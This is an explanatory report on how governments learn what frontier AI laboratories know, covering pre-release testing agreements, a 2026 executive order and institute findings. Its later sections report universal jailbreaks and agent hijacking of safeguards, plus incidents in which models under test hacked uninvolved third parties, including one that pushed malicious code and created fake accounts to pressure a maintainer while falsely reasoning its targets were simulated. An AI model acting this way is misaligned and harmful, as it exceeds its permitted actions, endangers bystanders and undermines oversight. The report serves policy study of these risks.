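# How Governments Learn What Frontier AI Laboratories Know, and How Secrets Are Kept

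## What do AI laboratories know that governments need?

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known American ones. Each tests a new model during training and for some weeks afterwards, and its staff often use the model before customers can. The laboratory therefore knows what the model can do, and where its safeguards fail, before any government official does. Governments need this knowledge to defend networks, control exports and decide whether to object to a release. They get it through five main routes: access to models before release, testing by government institutes, classified briefings, exchanges of staff, and legal duties to report. Both governments and laboratories want to keep much of it confidential.

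In early April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations a model called Mythos, which can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. The company kept it from the public because attackers would want it too. The chief information officers of US federal agencies, who look after some of the country's most heavily targeted networks, had to decide what to patch and how fast. One person told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW, "Nobody briefed us on [Mythos]" (*Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, carried by Defense One, 2026). Anthropic itself briefed the officers in early May, about a month after the model's first release.

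Intelligence agencies already had Mythos, so part of the government had knowledge that many of the people who needed to act on it lacked. The laboratory was not the obstacle. By one account, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had largely stopped agency technology chiefs from making their own decisions about AI models, though another person said it had lobbied for wider access in some cases.

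Four public bodies receive most of the information that AI laboratories share with governments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in October 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and signals intelligence, has a key role in the voluntary American testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government, and the NSA's British counterparts have said that they got access to Mythos through it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on the makers of general-purpose models and can demand documents from them.

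### Seven kinds of knowledge

Test results inform the widest range of decisions, including whether to warn the public, speed up patching or object to a release. The most consequential example so far concerns encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the NSA publicly urged a move to newer encryption sooner than the companies had anticipated. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and build on it. Even without the proof, a leaked result of this sort helps a rival by showing which line of attack is worth funding.

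Governments need to know about weaknesses in safeguards for a narrower decision, whether a model can stay on the market. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added protections against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a prompting method that gets round those protections. Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without government approval. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had argued in a series of frantic calls that other available models could easily do the same thing, but the officials did not accept this.

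Later tests supported Anthropic's argument, though the company ran them itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The two sides still disagree about the background. An administration official said in Axios's *"They screwed us"* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source close to the company said in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government had heard about the release several times beforehand and had not objected. In either case, officials had Anthropic's claim in time but had no way to check it in an afternoon.

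Anybody with an account can use a leaked jailbreak immediately, without stealing the model. But a jailbreak becomes less useful once the developer defends against it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Officials can learn from incidents whether a laboratory can contain its own models, and who else may be exposed. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. The models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks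 before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If such details leaked before the security holes were fixed, they would mostly help attackers.

OpenAI described one of the models in that incident as "an internal-only prototype" and has since deactivated and encrypted it, Fortune (2026) reported. An executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages American developers to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before public release. A model that its developer never plans to release may never come up for that review, but it can still break into servers. Officials need to know how laboratories use such models to decide whether rules should start at release or earlier. Competitors would also like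 to know, since the answer shows how far ahead a company is.

Knowing a laboratory's training plans and compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) lets officials anticipate a new model. A testing institute can schedule staff, and a regulator can tell whether the model will cross a legal threshold. A leak would mainly benefit competitors, who could work out the laboratory's costs and probable release dates.

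Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models stronger. Officials seldom need to know how a method works, but they do need to know its effect. If a new method halves the compute that a given capability requires, some models that a legal threshold in FLOP was meant to cover will fall below it. A laboratory can report that reduction as a single number without revealing the method. A rival company or foreign state that obtained the method itself would benefit from it permanently.

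Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. For most decisions, officials need assurance that the weights are secure and enough access to test the model, but not a copy of the weights. A thief could do more with the model than a paying customer can. Anthropic's filters, for example, are separate, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations, so a thief could run the stolen model without them.

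The table ranks the seven kinds by judgment, since nobody has measured either column.

| Kind of knowledge | Use to officials | Damage if it leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | Very high | Moderate, but high if they point to a new attack |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | High | High until the company fixes them |
| Incidents | High | Moderate, mostly before repairs |
| Internal use of unreleased models | High | Moderate, mostly commercial |
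| Training plans and compute | High for planning | Low to moderate, mostly commercial |
| Algorithmic secrets | Low, beyond their effect on compute | Very high and permanent |
| Weights | Low, beyond assurance that they are secure | Very high and permanent |

Officials benefit most from knowing what a model can do and when it will arrive, and a leak of that information is usually survivable. A government can therefore learn a good deal without taking custody of the material whose loss would harm a laboratory most. The encryption work is the exception, because describing the capability comes close to describing the method. Some kinds of testing also work better with access to a model's internals, which gives officials a reason to seek the items towards the bottom of the table.

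### Secrets on the government's side

Companies and governments protect secrets under different rules. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The usual step is a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which the recipient promises not to share the information. A government classifies information when it formally decides that disclosure would harm national security. Only people who need the information for their work and hold a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check, may then receive it. An engineer who knows a model well may therefore not be allowed to hear why a government is worried about it.

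That happened in June. The order against Fable 5 gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and by then the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. A similar problem had arisen in the preceding weeks. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would get Mythos, and the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. If the suspicion rested on intelligence, Anthropic had chosen its partner without a fact that officials held, the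 reverse of the federal information officers' position.

Weapons are the other large gap. A laboratory that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a nuclear device needs people who can judge whether the model's answers are right, and much of the information they would check against is classified. The same goes for code-breaking. VandeHei notes that some of the NSA's best tools have long been highly classified, so a laboratory cannot easily tell whether its mathematics is new to the agency. He also writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The companies that made those models may not learn the full reason.

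### Two early proposals

Researchers proposed a regular flow of information well before these disputes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a plan for a pilot scheme in June 2023, the same week that three laboratories promised the British government early access to their models. The plan, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, described a "foresight gap" in which the government could not foresee advances in AI capabilities and so made policy in a hurry after each launch.

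Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a "training run report", which laboratories would send voluntarily to the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence. A laboratory would file a first version before training, ideally a month ahead, and fuller versions during training, before release and after release. The report would list every evaluation and its result, including tests for hacking and weapon design. It would also give the amount of compute, the number and type of chips, and the location of the data centre. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that early access to a model could not replace the reports, because they would arrive before the model was finished and would include results from tests that the government lacked the skill to run. They proposed a staff of three, which now looks very small.

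They raised two objections themselves. The first was that the reports could leak to competitors or criminals, though they thought this unlikely with a small unit under strict security. The second, which is harder to dismiss, was that a company that must hand over whatever its tests reveal has a reason to test less. They suggested assurances about how officials could use the information, and perhaps protection from liability.

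Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, took up the same problem after sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They had promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to share with trusted actors such as home governments what they could not publish. Belfield lists eight items that a company could disclose before a large training run:

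- the start and end dates;
- the expected compute;
- a description of the training data;
- the expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold;
- the plan for monitoring the model during training;
- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing cluster;
- the security measures;
- the teams that will test the model, with their time and resources.

The items are more useful together because an official can check one against another. Suppose a company declares a 100-day run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that rate. That comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If the company reports only 10^26, the official can ask why the figures differ. Belfield extends the check to capability, using "scaling laws", the observed regularities between a model's inputs and its performance, to get a rough idea of what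 such a run should produce. He does not discuss the risk that this check could expose a secret. If a company had a secret and much better training method, its model would be more capable than expected from its compute, and comparing these two fairly harmless numbers would reveal that the method exists.

Belfield is most definite about the sensitivity of security information. He says a company could tell the public that its protection is adequate, and tell only its home government which of the research organisation RAND's five security levels it has reached. He sees little commercial harm in naming the testers, since companies name them after training anyway. For five of the eight items, including dates, compute and data, he describes the competing interests and says only that someone must weigh them.

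Laboratories now share part of this, and have gone furthest in giving early access. Anthropic has promised US officials expanded access before release to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. OpenAI released its mid-2026 models widely after weeks of discussion with officials, according to *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (Claims Journal, 2026). Some companies have stated their RAND level. There has been less progress on the items that would close the foresight gap. Belfield cited an American duty to report training plans under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act still requires documentation of training and compute. Anthropic's June 2026 list of commitments does not cover training dates, compute or results during training. The encryption warnings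 did give officials foresight, through private conversations.

Neither proposal has an entry for jailbreaks found after release or for incidents, the two kinds of knowledge that set off the disputes of June and July 2026. Anthropic now promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

### Four tests for a channel

Four questions help to compare the channels that carry this information to governments. The first is what a channel can convey. A document can record a test score, but little of the know-how that people gain by working together. The second is which decisions the channel has changed. The third is what can leak, which depends on the information's content, its legal protection and the recipient's security. The fourth is what distorts the information on the way, such as a company's commercial interest or an official's distrust.

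Anthropic's calls to the White House on June 12 are a simple test case. Anthropic claimed that other models could do the same, but gave officials no test results they could check for themselves. The calls changed nothing that day, and very little could have leaked from them. The officials on the line also knew that Anthropic stood to lose its newest product if nobody believed the claim.

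## What does a laboratory promise when it grants access before release?

Anthropic's calls on June 12 failed partly because officials could not check what the company told them. Pre-deployment access is meant to solve that problem by letting government testers use a model before customers can. The United States and Britain have arranged this access through memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent that normally have no legal force. Since August 2026 the United States has also had a voluntary framework under an executive order, but far less of that framework is public than of the memoranda.

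### The memoranda

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also covered joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks. MeriTalk reported that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to both companies about possible safety improvements. The announcement set no date for access to begin and did not define "major", which leaves a company some room to decide both.

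On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers want these versions because when a model refuses, for example, to write an attack on a power company's network, they learn something about its safeguards but not whether it could have written the attack. These versions are also more valuable to thieves than the released models.

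CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements at about the same time. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) attributes this to new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, which puts CAISI in charge of assessments related to national security. The 2024 announcement had described the work as safety research.

A company can leave its agreement whenever it likes. The agreements are not contracts, no statute backs them, and CAISI cannot delay or block a release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts who owns the test results, who may publish them or how long the testers must keep a model's details confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024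 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. In practice the government seems to control what CAISI publishes. Days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

The British memoranda are broader and cover testing in less detail. The government signed them with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three are non-binding and deal largely with AI in public services, scientific research and economic growth. The Anthropic memorandum mentions continued work with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks. OpenAI's goes a little further, with a plan to share technical information so that the government better understands those capabilities and risks. Google DeepMind made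 a separate research agreement with UK AISI, under which it shares proprietary models, data and ideas.

British testers got access without these documents. Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, eight months before the company and the government signed any such document. Access in Britain seems to rest mainly on the promises laboratories made in 2023 and on the working relationship since then. This makes the arrangement flexible, but a new chief executive or minister could change it without breaking any agreement.

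### Section 3 of the executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3, on access to models, assigns the work to the Treasury secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA), and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA, the agency that protects civilian federal networks). The commerce secretary has only a consulting role, even though the Commerce Department contains CAISI, which holds the agreements with the companies.

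Clause (a) requires these officials to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. Strictly, that phrase refers to the threshold, but commentators generally take it to cover the decision on each model as well. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned its clients.

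Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. Its first part lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify, without being shown the threshold, which is secret. This is the earliest point at which the order brings officials into contact with a new model.

The second part provides for access "for a period of up to 30 days". The order counts this period back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get it before the general public. The government is meant to get the model first, then the partners, then everyone else, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. News reports, including O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, usually describe the period as coming before public release instead.

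Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements in six areas: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the content of these requirements to later negotiation. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms concern whom the testers may tell about what they learn. Cybersecurity terms deal with outsiders who break into the system, and insider-risk terms with employees who abuse their access to it. Intellectual-property terms would protect a company's methods if testers came across them.

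The limits on use may be the hardest to agree on, because the NSA could use the models as well as test them. The Next Web reported that the agency was already using Mythos in the spring, and DiMolfetta writes that it wants access to "all" AI models. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed security agencies to work with industry on making the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Without a clear limit, a copy supplied for a month of testing could be used in an intelligence operation.

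Under the third part of clause (b), developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government gives up less than it appears to, because Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute. The clause also leaves alone the powers agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models.

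A routine paragraph at the end of the order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A laboratory whose secrets leaked from a government computer therefore could not sue under the six protections. To sue, it would need to rely on a signed agreement with the agency or some other law.

### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and went through it with company staff at the White House on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those invited. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies in the room agreed to the arrangement.

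The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many people in Washington had expected to read. An official told Axios that the White House had no duty to "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies had seen an earlier draft of the framework and sent back changes. At the August meeting they could not scan or photograph the final version, and they have since relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

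What is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source (the developer keeps the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
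- Employees have limited access to the model during the review.
- Companies should submit models that are close to release, not early versions.

Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. One person told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to recognize when they were making a frontier model. The rule on employees is also vague. Nolan takes it to refer to the laboratory's own staff, in which case it would restrict a company's internal use of its newest model for up to a month.

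The closed-source condition does not appear in the order. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed that it exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models worry Washington most, therefore fall outside the vetting. They would probably not have given unreleased models to an American intelligence agency anyway, and CAISI can download and test open models after release; it has already published an evaluation of DeepSeek. Under the exemption, the government loses advance notice of open-weight models, mainly those from American companies.

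The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, although the White House completed it only weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text of its framework for testing AI models, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Two Democratic senators then demanded answers about the industry's influence on the framework, Gold (2026) wrote on October 6 in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The text had still not appeared on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know, including whether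 companies may share models with foreign governments.

Secrecy also discourages participation. Semafor reported that companies that were not part of the August briefing, including most smaller developers, may decline a review because they know too little about it.

### Choosing trusted partners

The selection of trusted partners began before the framework existed. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to a small group of customers, at the government's request. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants with the government. O'Brien describes them as customers the administration had approved. The same day the administration let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both laboratories, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House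 is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and that nobody has published the criteria. The purpose may be to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which the order mentions. Another section of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can qualify. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

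Without criteria, a refused applicant cannot show that officials made a mistake, and outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was a security judgment or a favour. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but little in the public rules would prevent it.

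### What fits into 30 days

No public document gives a timetable for the review, so this one is a guess with round numbers. Suppose the window opens on a Monday, which gives the testers 22 working days. They have 200 hacking tasks and run the model ten times on each, at two hours a run. That is 4,000 hours of running time, but 50 copies of the model in parallel would finish in 80 hours.

Reading the results takes longer. At ten minutes per attempt, five analysts would need a little over eight working days to read all 2,000. Software can do a first pass, but people have to check the surprising cases, since a model may have failed because the test was broken or succeeded by cheating.

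| Days | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 1–4 | Set up secure hosting, accounts and logs, and check the version with reduced safeguards |
| 5–17 | Run the tests and read the results as they arrive |
| 18–22 | Write the report, settle a view among the agencies and brief the company |
| 23–30 | Fix problems and retest |

Eight days is very little time for fixes. By De Mooy's count, Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June while the company built a filter against a single jailbreak and persuaded officials to accept it. Politics took up some of that time, but at the same pace, a similar flaw reported on day 22 would not be resolved until day 41. The request for nearly finished models lets testers examine something close to the real product, but it adds to the pressure because they find problems late.

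The testing itself fits more easily, judging by the few cases with known dates. METR, a non-profit that tests models for several laboratories, had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025 and described its testing time as relatively short. After jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British institutes wrote in November 2024 that more time could have widened their findings. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to government approval for a broad launch in 12 days, though officials had seen its capabilities beforehand.

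Thirty days may be a compromise. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), an early draft of the order reportedly required a 90-day review and the laboratories reportedly wanted 14 days, though the White House had not confirmed the laboratories' request.

De Mooy is more concerned about the rules for the review period than about its length. The handling of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. She proposes a fixed maximum period, after which the release should go ahead by default unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. That would protect companies from an indefinite wait. But it would also let a model go ahead when a slow or understaffed reviewer hadn't finished testing it, so the proposal only makes sense if the agencies have enough testers.

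### Is voluntary access enough?

Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. The Next Web complains that a company could discover a dangerous capability, decline to submit the model and legally release it anyway. CAISI has no power to demand documents or get a court order. The Congressional Research Service adds that gaps will open if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly or if the review is too short.

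The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary in name only". A company that watched the government force Anthropic's models offline will think hard before refusing a request. OpenAI complied two weeks later, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, makes much the same argument as the Center.

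Both complaints have merit because they concern different powers. The access agreements give CAISI no way to stop a release. Other parts of the government can sometimes stop one through export controls, but those controls are not formally tied to the test results. As a result, in June the government took drastic action on weak evidence, while an agency with testing experience had no formal part in the decision. A rule requiring officials to consult the testers first would add little burden, but no public information shows whether the framework has one.

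The best argument for voluntary terms is that they worked quickly. Without a new law, the government obtained agreements from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which The Next Web counts as all five major American developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including evaluations of models that were never released. Congress has still not passed a law requiring such tests.

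It is less clear how willingly the companies signed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering stricter oversight, including clearance of new models before release. Cooperation gave companies a way to avoid stricter oversight, so they would lose part of their reason to stay if that threat faded. Meta is also not among the five, although it attended the August meeting. Legal duties would fix some of these problems and create others, as the European rules show.

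The NSA leads on setting the secret threshold and also decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, non-profit bodies that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

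These centres would be well placed to find technical errors, such as a benchmark that a model can pass by luck. They would be more independent of the laboratories than of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. An extra assessor would also take up some of the 30 days and give more people access to an unreleased model.

De Mooy's suggestion for the threshold needs no new institution. Export-control rules have for decades published simple technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could do the same by publishing the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review and keeping the test questions classified. A developer could then estimate before training whether its model would need a review. An outsider still could not check a particular NSA decision,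 a problem the Federation's proposal addresses.

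## What have government AI institutes learned from testing?

UK AISI says that by December 2025, two years after its founding, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields that include hacking, chemistry and biology. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Neither institute seems to have published a newer total. The two numbers are not comparable, since one model can go through several evaluations. A quick run through a question bank also counts the same as a project of several months. Access before release is only worth having if the testers find something, so their findings, and what developers and officials did about them, matter more than the totals.

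### The safeguard flaws of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser and other software on the user's behalf. CAISI's engineers used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two security weaknesses. In September OpenAI said the weaknesses could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

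The CAISI engineers first thought the weaknesses were useless, because OpenAI's other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. They then combined the weaknesses with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

UK AISI also worked with OpenAI, testing whether somebody could get help with biological weapons from ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 despite the safeguards. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, and versions with some protections switched off, so that they could see which layer had failed. The work began before release and continued afterwards. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of flaws, and OpenAI changed its software, policy enforcement and filters in response.

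Anthropic let both institutes attack successive versions of the filters on its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, including some versions not yet deployed. The testers found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets round the safeguards for many harmful requests. It worked by disguising the conversation from the filters. Anthropic said it redesigned the underlying safeguard instead of fixing only that flaw.

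Most of these details come from the companies, which had an interest in describing the cooperation as a success. UK AISI published its own account of the work with both developers in the same month. I still put a lot of weight on these findings, because the flaws had got past OpenAI's and Anthropic's own security teams.

 

The same accounts leave out how many flaws the companies had already found themselves, so the institutes' share of the total is unknown.

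### Six hours with GPT-5.5

In April 2026 UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the time of its release and rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts also tested the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking.

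UK AISI could not properly test that final version, so the public knew from a government finding that the safeguards had failed but had only OpenAI's assurance that they now worked. Transformer concludes that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the model was safe to release. That may be a little strong, since OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts, but the complaint about the lack of outside verification is fair. The original attack took less than a working day, so another day or two of testing the finished safeguards would have been a quick check.

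Two months earlier, the institute had published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may therefore still be vulnerable to others the technique generates.

### The Zero Energy range

UK AISI tests what models can do with their safeguards off, partly by using cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. The most striking result so far comes from The Last Ones, one of the older ranges, which represents a small, weakly defended company. Its designers planted a 32-step route for the model to find. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

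Zero Energy is much harder. It represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted attack route. The institute built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate zones, for corporate, management and research systems. The models were told to take administrative control of the research zone but got no hints.

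UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on December 1. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
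| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The result is unlikely to be luck. If the twelve runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of winning them all. The institute also saw the models form hypotheses about the defences, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Some of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold, though the models still had no login credentials. But the models might have done better with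 a human expert steering them or a larger budget, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on November 17. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The test may have prompted these changes, but the timing does not prove it. OpenAI had been preparing stronger safeguards since before it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

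The official response is easier to trace. On the day of publication the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised its advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. This is probably the clearest public case of an institute's test leading directly to government advice. It helped that the NCSC had reviewed the range and did not need persuading that it was realistic.

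### An accident in July

In July 2026, UK AISI's hacking evaluations went wrong when models acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI models were involved. The worst case was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which a small group of approved organisations already had. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI (2026) says the model submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no harm.

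The institute had some warning that its test environments were imperfect. In April, an AI agent it had put in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. The institute changed its security and monitoring after July, and the models had no internet access during the Zero Energy tests. Laboratories made similar mistakes that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) adds a Google case to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

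Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often used invalid arguments in its reasoning to claim that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

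Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model recognised the simulation, because in July the same reasoning appeared when the target was real.

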